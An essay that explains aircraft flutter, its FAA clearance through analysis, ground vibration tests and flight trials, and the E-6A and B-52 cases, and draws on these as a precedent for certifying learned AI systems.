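# Flutter Clearance of Aircraft as a Precedent for Certifying Learned Systems

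## What flutter is and why calculation alone does not rule it out

Flutter is a vibration of an aircraft structure that draws energy from the airflow and grows instead of dying out. It can tear off a wing or a tail within seconds. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) dates the first recorded case to 1916, on a Handley Page O/400 bomber, and later cases have involved racing aircraft, jet fighters and home-built machines flying at 55 miles an hour.

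Engineers calculate an aircraft's flutter behaviour long before it flies, but they do not rely on the calculation alone. They shake the aircraft on the ground to check their model of it, and then a test crew flies it at increasing speeds and watches how its vibrations die out. The aircraft gets its clearance only after these tests. Clearance is a decision, based on evidence, that the aircraft may operate within stated limits.

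Developers of artificial intelligence seem to face a similar problem with learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes from parameters adjusted by training rather than rules written by hand. Nobody can calculate in advance everything such a system will do, but someone still has to decide where people may use it. Writers on AI have compared this problem with flight testing and aircraft certification in general, but nobody seems to have examined the comparison with flutter at length. Flutter is an interesting test of the comparison because engineers have good equations for it and still require flight tests. How well the comparison applies to learned systems depends on why the equations are not enough.

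### How the air feeds a vibration

A flexible structure vibrates when struck, in a limited set of patterns called modes. Each mode has its own shape, frequency and damping. A wing, for example, has a bending mode, in which the tip moves up and down, and a torsion mode, in which the wing twists along its length. A mode's natural frequency is the rate at which it vibrates after being struck, with nothing else acting on it. Adding stiffness raises that frequency, and adding mass lowers it. Damping is the rate at which the vibration dies out. If damping is zero, the vibration continues undiminished, and if damping is negative, it grows.

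Three kinds of force act on a vibrating wing in flight. Elastic forces pull the wing back towards its resting shape, and inertia carries it past that shape. These two only pass energy back and forth, but aerodynamic forces can add energy to the motion or remove it. Aerodynamic forces grow with dynamic pressure, which is half the density of the air times the square of the speed. Doubling an aircraft's speed at the same altitude therefore makes these forces four times as strong, while the structure becomes no stiffer.

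Whether the air adds energy to the wing's motion depends on timing. Norton (1990), in *Structures Flight Test Handbook*, a US Air Force manual for new test engineers, explains this with bending and torsion. If the wing reaches its highest point at the same moment as its greatest nose-down twist, the air does no net work over a cycle, and the wing is stable. If the twist instead lags a quarter of a cycle behind the bending, the nose points up while the wing rises, which adds lift, and down while the wing falls, which reduces lift. In both cases the change in lift pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving, which adds energy to the motion.

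The structure itself has little damping to counter this. Norton puts it at about 2 percent for an ordinary aluminium airframe and about 1 percent for a composite one.

### A worked example with two modes

A pair of equations is enough to show how the lag arises. Let x₁ be the upward bending of a wing and x₂ its nose-down twist. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the natural frequencies of the two modes without any airflow, and let q be the dynamic pressure. The positive constants a and b set how strongly motion in one mode changes the air force on the other. Leaving out damping altogether:

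x₁″ + ω₁²x₁ + q·a·x₂ = 0

x₂″ + ω₂²x₂ − q·b·x₁ = 0

The double prime stands for acceleration. Flutter depends on the two coupling terms having opposite signs. Nose-down twist pushes the wing down, while upward bending pushes the nose further down. If the signs matched, the air would act like another spring joining the two modes and could return only the energy it received from them.

Now look for a motion in which both modes oscillate at one shared frequency ω. Such a motion exists only if

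(ω₁² − ω²)(ω₂² − ω²) + q²ab = 0,

and solving for ω² gives

ω² = (ω₁² + ω₂²)/2 ± √[((ω₂² − ω₁²)/2)² − q²ab].

With no airflow (q = 0) this returns the two natural frequencies. As q rises the square root shrinks and the two values move towards each other. They meet at

q = (ω₂² − ω₁²) / (2√(ab)).

Past that point, the quantity under the root is negative and ω becomes complex, so the amplitude of the oscillation changes exponentially. One of the two resulting motions decays, and the other, called flutter, grows.

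Take ω₁² = 4, ω₂² = 9 and ab = 1:

| Dynamic pressure q | Lower ω² | Upper ω² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 2.4 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 2.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Flutter starts at q = 2.5. Raising q to 2.6 takes only about 2 percent more speed, but the vibration then grows by about 41 percent in every cycle and so doubles every two cycles. With a and b both equal to 1, the twist lags the bending by about 16 degrees at q = 2.6, which is enough to cause this growth. Norton warns that flutter on a real aircraft may damage the structure within two or three cycles.

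Stiffening a wing can lower the speed at which it flutters. If the wing is stiffened in bending, so that ω₁² rises from 4 to 5, flutter starts at q = 2.0, at a speed about 11 percent lower than before. The bending mode is now closer in frequency to the torsion mode, so a lower q is enough to close the gap between them. Stiffening the wing in torsion instead, so that ω₂² rises from 9 to 10, raises the onset to q = 3.0.

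Both effects have occurred in real aircraft. On the O/400 bomber, the left and right elevators flapped in opposite directions while the rear fuselage twisted. Engineers joined the elevators with a single tube, which raised the frequency of the flapping and moved it away from that of the fuselage. On the T-46 trainer, according to Norton, re-balancing the aileron, the control surface on the wing, made its frequency match that of wing bending, and the aircraft fluttered in a flight test. An aircraft rigid enough to eliminate flutter would be too heavy, so designers make sure that flutter would occur only at speeds beyond the envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and other conditions within which the aircraft may operate.

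### What real calculations leave out or get wrong

Industrial flutter calculations follow the same steps with many more modes. A computer model of the structure supplies the masses and stiffnesses, a second model supplies the air forces, and the engineer solves for frequency and damping at one speed after another. The results are useful but fallible. The textbook chapter *Dynamic Aeroelasticity* ranks flutter as the hardest to predict of the effects that arise when air bends a structure. A Tech Briefs description of a small wing that NASA flew to study the problem calls the predictions "often unreliable".

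Some of the error in flutter calculations comes from modeling the structure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lists these sources of error in *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024). Joints need particular care, especially those that connect an engine to its pylon and the pylon to the wing. Hinges and actuators develop free play, a looseness that lets a control surface move slightly before anything resists it, and wear makes it worse. Air trapped in a hydraulic actuator changes its stiffness. Skin panels can buckle under heavy load. Paint, repairs, ice and fuel all shift the mass. Damping is even harder to model, and engineers have to measure it because they do not fully understand its sources.

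Modeling the airflow also introduces errors, and the worst occur near the speed of sound. At those speeds, air flows faster than sound over some parts of a wing and slower over others, and shock waves form between the two regions and shift as the surface moves. Kehoe counts 21 cases of control surfaces buzzing in this speed range between 1947 and 1956, and engineers still regarded the range as the most critical for flutter in 1995. Tails are hard to model at any speed. The FAA warns that where a fin and a horizontal surface meet, effects that hardly matter on a flat wing become significant, and forces acting in the plane of one surface can change the stability of the whole tail.

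The control system can also contribute to flutter. An autopilot's sensors pick up structural vibration along with the motion of the aircraft, and if the autopilot responds by moving a control surface at the wrong moment, it strengthens the vibration. Norton records a case on the transport version of the KC-135, a military relative of the Boeing 707. The horizontal tail proved unstable in flutter tests, and Boeing's commercial 707 tail seemed to fix the problem, but the instability returned when crews tested the aircraft with its autopilot.

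Most of the standard methods are also linear, meaning they assume that twice the force produces twice the response. Free play breaks that assumption because a loose hinge offers no resistance to a very small movement and normal resistance to a larger one. Its stiffness therefore depends on how hard the surface is shaking.

### Unknown numbers and unknown form

These errors arise either because engineers have the right equation but are unsure of a number in it, or because the equation is missing a term whose form they may not know.

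An uncertain number in the equations is the easier problem. If ω₁² in the example lies somewhere between 4 and 5, then flutter starts somewhere between q = 2.5 and q = 2.0, and a careful designer plans for 2.0. The FAA recommends this approach on a much larger scale, varying the stiffnesses, masses and aerodynamic coefficients around their expected values to see which of them the result is sensitive to. An error in one of these values can still be fatal. During early flights of the Arava, a small Israeli transport, the wing was less stiff than the one engineers had cleared because a mechanic had not tightened the bolt that held a strut to it. The wing fluttered and broke, killing several people. In principle, an analyst could have found the danger with the existing equations by trying a low enough value for that stiffness.

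If the example had needed a third mode, such as a loose rudder, no choice of ω₁, ω₂, a and b would have revealed the missing term. Engineers call behaviour that the equations leave out "unmodelled dynamics". The FAA does not use these terms, but it handles uncertain values and missing terms differently. It asks for more calculation when values are uncertain. It lists shock effects and control-surface buzz among phenomena "not presently amenable to analyses" and wants them evaluated in flight. It also treats flight testing as a necessary part of the proof for any new design.

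Physicists know the equations of airflow, including shock waves, and computers can now solve them together with the equations of the structure. But each solution takes a great deal of computing, and a clearance needs answers for every combination of speed, altitude, fuel and payload. Engineers therefore use simpler equations that leave out some of the physics, and the person who signs the clearance is not much better off than if the full equations were unknown.

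### The E-6A

The E-6A, a Navy communications aircraft that Boeing derived from the 707, shows what can happen when a flutter model leaves something out. By early 1989 Boeing had finished the main flight tests. The flutter predictions showed no instability, and the flutter flights had gone well. Then engineers found that some skin panels had too short a fatigue life, and they wondered whether to check flutter again. In *The E 6 Program Taught Me the Realities of Flight Test*, a talk to peers, the test pilot, Whites, recalled much argument over whether the extra flights were necessary. Whites had cleared other 707 derivatives and expected no trouble.

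On 16 February 1989 Whites took the aircraft to 460 knots at 15,000 feet, about 89 percent of the speed of sound, and kicked a rudder pedal to set the tail vibrating. It was the last test point of the day. The signal from the tip of the fin ran for about 2.75 seconds and went flat. The aircraft landed safely with roughly a third of its fin missing, as UPI (1989) reported the same day, along with a Boeing spokesman's admission that the company had no idea what had gone wrong. The accident record kept by the Aviation Safety Network adds damage to the right horizontal stabiliser. (Norton dates this first loss to 1988, but the news report settles the matter.)

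Boeing assigned some of its best flutter specialists to the problem, but they could not find a mechanism. They rebuilt the tail and planned a more cautious series of flights, increasing speed in steps of one hundredth of the speed of sound, hoping to see something in the data before the fin broke again. In September, at about 84 percent of the speed of sound, Whites had a feeling that something was changing. The crew and the control room reviewed the data for about twenty minutes and decided to continue. Whites then kicked the rudder at a speed that the February flight had passed through unharmed, and the fin came off a second time.

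The kick had been 20 pounds stronger than the usual 160 to 180, which turned out to be a clue. The E-6A's rudder actuator was more powerful than the standard 707's. It could push with about 25,000 pounds of force rather than 20,000, and it moved the rudder at 65 degrees a second rather than forty-something. It pushed against a spar inside the fin and was strong enough to twist the spar while it turned the rudder. The twisting unlocked a small tab on the rudder, the tab drove the rudder further, and the fin sprang back the other way. According to Whites, the fin was already coming off after one such cycle. A new analysis showed one mode becoming unstable below the design dive speed, which is the highest speed engineers design an aircraft for and is above its normal operating limit. The earlier predictions had shown no such instability.

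Boeing strengthened the spar and fitted a pressure reducer to limit how hard the actuator could push. The Navy flew its aircraft under a lower speed limit in the meantime, and about 18 months passed before Boeing cleared the whole envelope. In November 1990, Norton still listed both the mechanism and the cure as unknown.

This is a pilot's account from memory, so the engineering details call for some caution. Still, the 20 pounds are hard to explain as a wrong number in a sound equation. In a linear model, a harder kick produces a larger vibration but doesn't change the damping, so it cannot make a stable tail unstable. The rebuilt fin may have differed a little from the original, which would also help explain why it failed at a lower speed. But the account of an actuator bending its own support and freeing a tab suggests that the first model left out a mechanism. The engineers learned about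 it by losing two fins, and could then calculate its effect.

### What a learned system is

Most learned systems today are neural networks, which are fixed arrangements of simple arithmetic. The program takes in a list of numbers that stand for a text or an image, multiplies them by other numbers called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome to the next layer, which does the same. The parameters start out random. In training, the program works through a very large number of examples in batches. After each batch, it measures how far its output was from the desired one and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, ends up with billions of parameters, none of which a person chose.

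Anyone who holds a learned system's file can read every parameter exactly, and the arithmetic is known exactly too. By the standards of flutter analysis, the developer has all the numbers and the form of the equation. The developer can also get the exact output for any single input by running the system. But nobody can derive from the parameters how the system will behave in new situations.

In the flutter example, ω₁ represents the stiffness and mass of a wing in bending, and one line of algebra turns it and three other numbers into the dynamic pressure at which the wing fails. A single parameter in a large network generally represents nothing an engineer could name, and no formula turns billions of them into a boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, though research on the insides of networks has made some progress. Testing every input is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 10,000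 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different strings of a hundred words. Once a system is in use, people and other programs react to its outputs, and their reactions return to it as new input, in a loop that nobody has equations for.

Among the difficulties in flutter analysis, shock waves seem the closest parallel to the problem of certifying learned systems. The equations exist, but getting the needed answer from them takes more computation than is practical, so flight tests are necessary. Norton, Kehoe and the FAA write only about aircraft, so this parallel is an inference, and it has an obvious weakness. In a flight test approaching the speed of sound, a flutter engineer knows which quantity to raise in steps and which to monitor, but it is not clear what either quantity would be for a learned system.

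## How an aircraft is cleared of flutter

In June 2026 Airbus spent three days in Toulouse shaking its first A350F, the freighter version of the A350 airliner. According to Airbus' *Pushing the A350F to the limits* (2026), this ground vibration test took two years to prepare. The engineers wanted to check, before the first flight, whether the aircraft vibrated as they had calculated. For the first three months of flying, Airbus planned flight flutter trials, in which a crew takes the aircraft up to its design dive speed.

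The ground test and the flights are the most visible parts of a clearance, but engineers also test individual components, correct their calculation and sometimes build a wind-tunnel model. A regulator then has to accept the evidence as a whole.

### What the calculation has to show

According to the FAA, the earliest American flutter rule, a single sentence from 1931, required that "no surface shall show any signs of flutter or appreciable vibration" in any condition of flight. It included no method for preventing flutter and no speed that a test pilot had to reach to prove its absence. A 1934 revision required designers to join the elevators together, the cure that had worked on the O/400 bomber, and to balance the ailerons. It also required a ground vibration test for some aircraft. In the mid-1940s regulators introduced a margin, a required distance between the permitted conditions and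 those in which engineers expect failure. They raised the airspeed up to which an aircraft had to be free of flutter by a factor of 1.2.

The current rule for transport aircraft is section 25.629 of the Federal Aviation Regulations, and the FAA's August 2024 circular, AC 25.629-1C, describes one accepted way of meeting it. The manufacturer must show that the aircraft is free of flutter at every combination of speed and altitude up to 15 percent above the design dive speed. The manufacturer need not go beyond the speed of sound if the dive speed is below it and damping does not drop sharply as the aircraft approaches it.

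The 15 percent applies to equivalent airspeed, the speed that would produce the same dynamic pressure at sea level. Dynamic pressure grows with the square of speed, so 15 percent more speed means 32 percent more dynamic pressure. The old factor of 1.2 meant 44 percent more. The FAA's *Means of Compliance with Title 14 CFR, Part 23, § 23.629, Flutter* (2004), a guide for makers of small aeroplanes, still uses that factor.

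With a 15 percent margin in speed, the two-mode wing that fluttered at q = 2.5 can have a dive speed no higher than q = 1.89. If the real wing is stiffer in bending than calculated, with ω₁² at 5 instead of 4, it flutters at q = 2.0. The aircraft can still reach its dive speed safely, with about 3 percent of speed to spare. An error of 30 percent in the bending stiffness would use up the whole margin.

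The calculation must also show enough damping. Engineers often express damping as a number g, and in one common method they assume that the structure alone gives every mode a g of 0.03. They calculate the effect of the air separately. Up to the design dive speed, the air must not add energy to any significant mode. Between the dive speed and 15 percent above it, the air may add energy, but no more than the assumed structural damping can absorb.

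Another common method includes the damping of each mode in the calculation, preferably using measured values. Each significant mode must then keep a damping, g, of at least 0.03 up to the dive speed and stay stable up to 15 percent above it. A mode that had less than 0.03 at zero airspeed must instead keep at least its zero-airspeed value, and no less than 0.02. These limits apply only to the analysis, and the FAA deliberately sets no minimum for the damping that a crew measures in flight.

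Automatic flight controls need their own margins because they can strengthen a vibration, as the KC-135's autopilot did. For any one control loop, the analyst should show a gain margin of 6 decibels and, separately, a phase margin of 60 degrees. The gain margin means the aircraft would stay stable even if the loop responded twice as strongly as intended. The phase margin means it would stay stable even if the response came a sixth of a cycle early or late, or about 0.06 seconds for a vibration of three cycles a second. Both margins apply up to the design dive speed, beyond which they may shrink steadily to zero at the edge of the 15 percent extension.

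The aircraft must also stay free of flutter after something has gone wrong. The speed limit for these cases is lower. It is the design dive speed or a line roughly 15 percent above the design cruising speed, whichever is faster at a given altitude. The FAA's list includes:

- fuel in the wrong tanks because the crew mismanaged it
- ice that builds up after a failure in the de-icing system, or on an aircraft that should not have been in icing conditions
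- a break in any single part of the structure that holds an engine or a large external fuel tank
- a single failure in any device that the designers fitted to prevent flutter
- two or more engines stopped
- damage from a bird strike, and other structural damage that the regulations already require designers to consider
- the loss of two hydraulic systems or two electrical systems, on aircraft that rely on the control system's stiffness or damping to prevent flutter
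- any other combination of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be extremely improbable, which means less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours.

The manufacturer has to assume the double hydraulic and electrical failures whatever their calculated probability.

### Testing the parts

Engineers take some of the stiffnesses in the calculation from drawings and test individual parts where they do not trust the figures. To find the stiffness of a wing, they can fix its root in a rigid frame, apply a known torque to the tip and measure how far the wing twists at points along its length. The FAA warns in its guide for small aeroplanes that thin skin may buckle at a very low load, leaving the wing considerably less stiff in flight than measured.

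Engineers measure free play with a similar test. They block a control surface in place and push the trailing edge of its tab up and then down, increasing the force in steps and recording the movement. The tab first moves with almost no resistance and then begins to resist. On a graph of force against movement, the width of the low-resistance region is the free play, and the slope beyond it gives the stiffness of the mechanism.

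For large aircraft that depend on stiff actuators to prevent flutter, the FAA wants manufacturers to test each main actuator with its supporting structure. If they use a test bench, it should flex as the aircraft would. A test on a rigid bench would not have shown that the E-6A's rudder actuator twisted the fin spar.

### Measuring half of the equation

A ground vibration test takes place on the complete aircraft, usually a few weeks before its first flight. Giclais, Lubrina and Stephan (2016), in *Aircraft Ground Vibration Testing at ONERA*, a history from the French aerospace laboratory, explain its purpose with the basic equation of flutter:

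M·z″ + C·z′ + K·z = C_air·z′ + K_air·z

Here z stands for the displacements of many points on the aircraft, z′ for their velocities and z″ for their accelerations. M, C and K are tables of numbers describing the structure's mass, damping and stiffness. C_air and K_air describe the forces the air adds when the structure moves, and both depend on the square of the airspeed.

On the ground there is no airflow, so the right-hand side disappears and the force F from the test equipment takes its place:

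M·z″ + C·z′ + K·z = F

The engineers know F because they apply it, and they measure the motion that results. From these they work out the left-hand side of the equation, which is the half they can measure safely. In the two-mode example, a ground test would supply ω₁ and ω₂ but not a and b, which set how the air couples the modes. A ground vibration test therefore cannot make an aircraft flutter or show that it won't.

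### Support, shakers and sensors

Unlike an aircraft in flight, one being tested on the ground can bounce on its support. If it bounces at a frequency close to one of its own modes, the two motions mix and the measurement of that mode is wrong. The FAA's guide for small aeroplanes therefore recommends a support so soft that the whole aircraft bounces and sways at less than half the frequency of its lowest wing or fuselage mode. Letting half the pressure out of the tyres is often enough. Some teams instead hang the aircraft on springs or bungee cords, or rest it on air bags.

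*Aeroelastic Analysis Using Ground Vibration Test Modes* compares calculations for an airframe floating free and for the same airframe on bungee cords, and shows that a good support has little effect on the lowest elastic mode or the flutter speed of the wing. The cords moved the mode from 5.47 to 5.50 cycles a second and the wing's flutter speed from 441 to 442 feet per second. They also gave the airframe six slow rigid-body motions, at between 0.4 and 3.4 cycles a second, and made the whole aircraft unstable in pitch at an airspeed of 207 feet per second, an instability the free airframe did not have. The free airframe first fluttered at 404 feet per second, in its tail, so an analyst who mistook this instability for real flutter would have predicted flutter at about half the true speed.

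Most shakers work like loudspeakers. An alternating current drives a coil back and forth in a magnetic field, and a rod passes the motion to the aircraft. Every mode has node lines, along which the structure stays still as the rest vibrates, and a shaker on a node line produces almost no response in that mode. Engineers therefore attach shakers near the extremities, such as the wingtips and the end of the fuselage, where node lines are less likely. Two shakers on opposite wings can push together to excite the modes in which both wings move alike, or in opposition to excite those in which one wing rises as the other falls.

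On the A350F, Airbus connected shakers to the wingtips, the engines and the rear cone of the fuselage. It also shook the aircraft by moving the control surfaces back and forth at steadily changing frequencies. Accelerometers recorded the response.

*AIRBUS A350 XWB GVT* (Lubrina, Giclais and colleagues, 2014) is the fullest technical account of such a test. French and German specialists tested the A350-900, the first member of the A350 family, in April and May 2013. They measured vibration at about 1 to 50 cycles a second, using more than 500 accelerometers read simultaneously. They repeated the measurements for two fuel loads and for several settings of the hydraulics that hold the control surfaces. The vibration teams worked two shifts a day, and Airbus continued to assemble the aircraft during the third.

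### Finding the modes

To find the modes, engineers sweep the shakers slowly through the frequency range and look for peaks in the response. A peak appears because of a cancellation. For a single mode with mass m, damping c and stiffness k, the equation is

m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = F.

When the shaker runs at the mode's natural frequency, the inertia term m·x″ and the stiffness term k·x cancel at every moment, so the force F balances only the damping term. Damping is small, so a modest force produces a large motion. The motion lags a quarter of a cycle behind the force, because the force is in phase with the velocity rather than the displacement.

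The FAA's guide gives three checks for whether a vibration peak is a single mode. The response must be at its maximum. All points on the aircraft must move exactly in step or exactly opposite to one another, a quarter of a cycle out of step with the force. When the engineers switch off the force, the vibration must die away smoothly at a single frequency. If it pulses as it fades, more than one mode is present. Once a peak passes these checks, the size and direction of the motion at each sensor give the shape of the mode.

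Engineers can tune the shakers to one mode at a time, adjusting the forces until that mode vibrates alone. This is slow but accurate. They can also sweep through many modes at once and have a computer fit a set of modes to the recorded response. The A350-900 team relied mainly on sweeps and tuned the shakers individually for three modes that involved the joints between engines and wings. In a separate two-day test of the nose landing gear, the team used only tuning, because the gear responded too unevenly to different levels of force for the fitting to work.

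According to Giclais and colleagues, most modes of a real aircraft change in stiffness and damping as the vibration gets larger, though for nearly all of them the change is small. The landing gear is an extreme case. Manufacturers want measurements from the strongest shaking the aircraft can take, but the test must not damage the aircraft because it has to fly soon afterwards. On the A350-900, the team began with a gentle frequency sweep. A computer then calculated the largest force that would stay within Airbus's acceleration limits at each frequency, and the team repeated the sweep at several levels of force.

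### Reading damping from a decay

Damping is the number that matters most in the flight trials, and engineers can read it from the way a vibration fades after the shaker stops. Let X₁ be the height of one peak and X₂ the height of the next. The natural logarithm of their ratio is the logarithmic decrement, δ:

δ = ln(X₁/X₂)

Each cycle of a steadily fading vibration shrinks it by the same ratio. If the vibration takes n cycles to fall to half its size, then

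δ = 0.693/n,

because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

Engineers usually compare damping with critical damping, the amount at which a displaced structure returns to rest without oscillating. For small δ, the fraction of critical damping is δ/2π. In the FAA's criterion, g is δ/π, twice that fraction.

A mode with 1.5 percent of critical damping has a logarithmic decrement δ of 2π × 0.015, or 0.094, so each peak is about 9 percent lower than the one before. Its amplitude halves in 0.693/0.094, or about 7.4, cycles. Its damping coefficient g is 0.03, the value assumed for the structure in the FAA's method.

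| g | Share of critical damping | Cycles to half amplitude | Time at 3 cycles a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3% | 3.7 | 1.2 s |
| 0.03 | 1.5% | 7.4 | 2.5 s |
| 0.02 | 1% | 11.0 | 3.7 s |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 22.1 | 7.4 s |
| 0 | 0% | never | never |

A crew can use the same calculation in flight, where the rate of decay reflects both structural damping and the effect of the air. As a mode approaches flutter, its vibration takes longer to fade.

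### How long a ground test takes

Earlier Airbus jets needed more than a month of ground vibration testing, according to Airbus' *Shaking things up* (2017). The A350-900 needed nine days of measurement, the longer A350-1000 two, and the A350F three. Much of the saving comes from using equipment already on the aircraft. Technicians normally glue hundreds of accelerometers to the skin, which can take several days and requires scaffolding. *Shock & Vibration, Aircraft/Aerospace, and Energy Harvesting, Volume 9* notes that the A350-900 already had about 100 accelerometers on board for its flight flutter trials. On the A350F, Airbus combined the flight instruments with self-contained sensors added for the test.

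A test in 2025 took longer. DLR's *UpLift* (2025) describes about two weeks of work on a D328, a regional aircraft that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is turning into a flying laboratory. The team supported it on air springs under its landing gear axles, fitted 237 accelerometers and found more than 50 modes. Deutsche Aircraft, which is carrying out the conversion, reports 45 hours of shaking at more than 20 positions, with the aircraft in three configurations. DLR wants a good general model because it plans to keep modifying the aircraft, for example by adding fuel tanks under the wingtips.

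Efficiency is probably only part of the reason the Airbus tests of the A350-1000 and the A350F were shorter. Both are variants of an aircraft whose model Airbus had already checked in 2013, so there was less to establish. Testing a new design with 100 sensors would be riskier, because two modes with similar shapes can look the same if the sensors cover too few points on the structure.

### Correcting the model

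Engineers then compare the measured modes with the calculated ones. Where the two differ, they usually adjust the model's stiffnesses until it reproduces the measurements. They have less reason to doubt the mass, because they have weighed the aircraft. They repeat the flutter calculation with the corrected model. On the A350-900, specialists began checking the results against the model on site during the test. For the A350F, Airbus reports a good overall match between test and prediction but gives no figures.

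Even a small correction to a calculated frequency can reduce the flutter margin significantly. Suppose engineers calculated a bending frequency of ω₁ = 2 for the two-mode wing, but the shakers find the peak at 2.12, which is 6 percent higher. Frequency depends on the square root of stiffness divided by mass, so the wing must be about 12 percent stiffer in bending than they thought. With ω₁² at 4.5, flutter starts at q = 2.25 instead of 2.5. If the design had exactly the required 15 percent margin before the test, it now has 9 percent. The engineers therefore learn before the aircraft flies that they must change the wing or accept a lower dive speed.

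Tests in the hangar do not check the aerodynamic terms. Engineers can adjust these terms to match wind-tunnel measurements and vary them in the calculation to see how much the result depends on them.

### Models in the wind tunnel

Some aircraft also need a flutter model, a small replica whose mass and stiffness are scaled so that it vibrates like the full-size aircraft. Boeing used such models for the B-52 bomber. Bartley explains in *Flight Flutter Testing of Multi-Jet Aircraft*, a Boeing paper from a 1958 symposium, that a thorough calculation would have needed about 20 modes, too many for the computers of the day. Boeing's engineers built the model's wings and fuselage around metal spars that reproduced the stiffness and covered them with balsa sections that reproduced the shape. They flew the model on a rod in a wind tunnel and raised the airspeed until it fluttered.

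A wind tunnel lets engineers reach flutter without endangering anyone. But the B-52 models flew at no more than about 200 miles an hour, so they could not reproduce the shock waves that form near the speed of sound. Where such effects are important, the FAA asks manufacturers to match the full-size aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound.

Computers can now handle far more than 20 modes, and manufacturers use flutter models mainly where they doubt the calculated air forces. The FAA mentions control surfaces, aircraft with the horizontal tail on top of the fin, and other arrangements in which one surface disturbs the flow over another. It also suggests using models to study failures that a crew could not reasonably test in flight.

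### Raising the speed

By the time an aircraft begins its flight flutter trials, its engineers have a prediction for every important mode. They need one to plan the flights. The calculation identifies the modes most likely to combine into flutter, and these are the modes that the crew has to disturb. At each test point the procedure runs as follows:

1. The pilot holds a chosen speed and altitude, with the fuel and payload that the plan specifies.
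2. The crew disturbs the structure, with a sharp movement of the controls or with a device built for the purpose.
3. Accelerometers record the response, and a radio link sends it to engineers on the ground.
4. The engineers work out the frequency and damping of each mode, add them to a plot against speed and compare them with the prediction.
5. If the trend suggests that the next point is safe, the test director clears the pilot to fly faster.

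The same three elements, excitation, measurement and analysis, go back to the first formal flutter trials in Germany in 1935, but the equipment has changed since. For excitation, Kehoe describes small rockets that fired for about 20 milliseconds, heavy weights swinging inside wingtips, and small vanes that stick out into the airflow and tilt back and forth. The Boeing 747 had vanes at its wingtips that swept from 1.5 to 7 cycles a second in 90 seconds. Many modern aircraft can send a signal straight to their own control surfaces, which requires little extra hardware but cannot always reach the highest frequencies. If the excitation is too weak, the damping estimates can be unreliable or the test can miss flutter altogether.

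On the B-52, Boeing raised the speed in steps of 5 to 20 knots. Kicking the controls took about three minutes per test point, including the analysis, but excited only two or three vibration modes. A sweep with a wingtip vane excited eight or nine and took about 15 minutes. The aircraft could reach its highest test speeds only in a dive, which left no time for a sweep, so the crews used the controls alone. Bartley considered this relatively safe because the earlier sweeps had identified the modes of concern.

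In a typical calculation, the damping of the critical mode first rises with speed, because the air removes energy from the vibration, and then falls towards zero. Engineers have a reason to stop if the measured damping turns downwards earlier or more steeply than predicted. The FAA wants manufacturers to look for a clear trend of damping against speed as they approach the highest test speed. If the measurements are too scattered to show one, the FAA wants them to fly enough test points to be reasonably confident that no adverse trend exists.

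Each sweep covers only one combination of speed, altitude and loading, so an aircraft needs many of them. The F-14 fighter needed 489 sweeps to clear its basic envelope, and the Gulfstream III business jet needed 177. Kehoe gives the length of an F-14 sweep as 15 seconds, so the shaking would have taken about two hours in total. Most of the effort must have gone into reaching the right conditions and analysing the results. Differences in fuel load alone can add many tests. Boeing tested 28 combinations on B-52s with large external tanks. To reproduce how fuel runs forward in a long dive, it divided a test tank into compartments and filled them with a mixture of water and glycerine. Boeing's trials of the B-52, the 707 and the KC-135 took about 250 flight hours altogether.

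The trials remain dangerous. The FAA's guide for small aeroplanes recommends parachutes, doors that the crew can release quickly, and a knotted rope along the length of a large cabin. It suggests flying some of the tests at about 9,000 feet to leave enough height to bail out. Without live analysis on the ground, a crew should normally try no more than two new speeds at any one altitude in a flight. Crews want to get the tests over with and tend to skip speed points, so the guide advises them to write a plan beforehand and keep to it.

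### What the flights leave to the model

A manufacturer must show that an aircraft is free from flutter up to 15 percent above its design dive speed. Flight trials go only as far as the demonstrated dive speed, the highest speed the test crew reaches, which is no higher than the design dive speed. If the design dive speed is 400 knots, the manufacturer must show freedom from flutter up to 460 knots, and the evidence for the last 60 knots comes from calculation, sometimes supported by a wind-tunnel model.

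Manufacturers show the margin by analysis rather than flight partly for safety. If a crew had to fly at 460 knots to prove the margin, the aircraft would need a further margin to make that flight safe. Some of the required conditions are also physically impossible to fly. The manufacturer has to add 15 percent to the equivalent airspeed while holding the Mach number constant, which requires denser air. The FAA notes that for some points near the bottom of the envelope, this leads to altitudes below sea level. An analyst can still calculate whether the aircraft would flutter under those conditions.

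Engineers also rely mostly on the model to assess failures, because no test programme could cover every broken engine mount with every fuel load at every altitude. A crew can simulate some failures in flight, and the FAA allows these tests to stop at a lower speed if other tests or analysis show that the aircraft would be safe up to the required limit.

So engineers rely on the model for the conditions they have not tested, and the tests give them grounds to trust it. The ground test checks the structural part of the model, and the flight tests check whether it predicts the right frequencies and damping in airflow. The flight tests also cover effects that the model leaves out, such as control-surface buzz, but only up to the demonstrated dive speed. A model that agrees with all of these tests could still be wrong in the 15 percent margin above that speed, which is a limit of the method. Such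 an error is less likely if the damping changes gradually and matches the prediction over many speeds, but it is still possible.

Boeing's policy on the B-52 followed this division. According to Bartley, crews flew only at speeds that wind-tunnel tests or analysis had already cleared with an adequate margin, and the flights were meant to confirm the prediction. On one occasion, with its large external tanks empty, the B-52 began to lose damping at its highest test speed, although the wind-tunnel model had shown an adequate margin for this loading and no trouble in the mode involved. Boeing's engineers measured the stiffness of the engine struts and the wing structure around them, and found that the model's stiffness values were badly wrong. Once they corrected these values, the model and the aircraft agreed well.

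Clearing the B-52 required both wind-tunnel and flight evidence. Engineers relying on the wind-tunnel result alone would have cleared the aircraft with a margin it did not have. The flights alone would have revealed a loss of damping at one loading, but not its cause or what would happen at higher speeds. The engineers who wrote about these trials did not discuss learned systems, but their practice suggests that testing such a system in ever harder conditions, the equivalent of the flights, would not be enough to clear it. Developers would also need a model, checked by those tests, that could predict the system's behaviour in conditions they had not tried.

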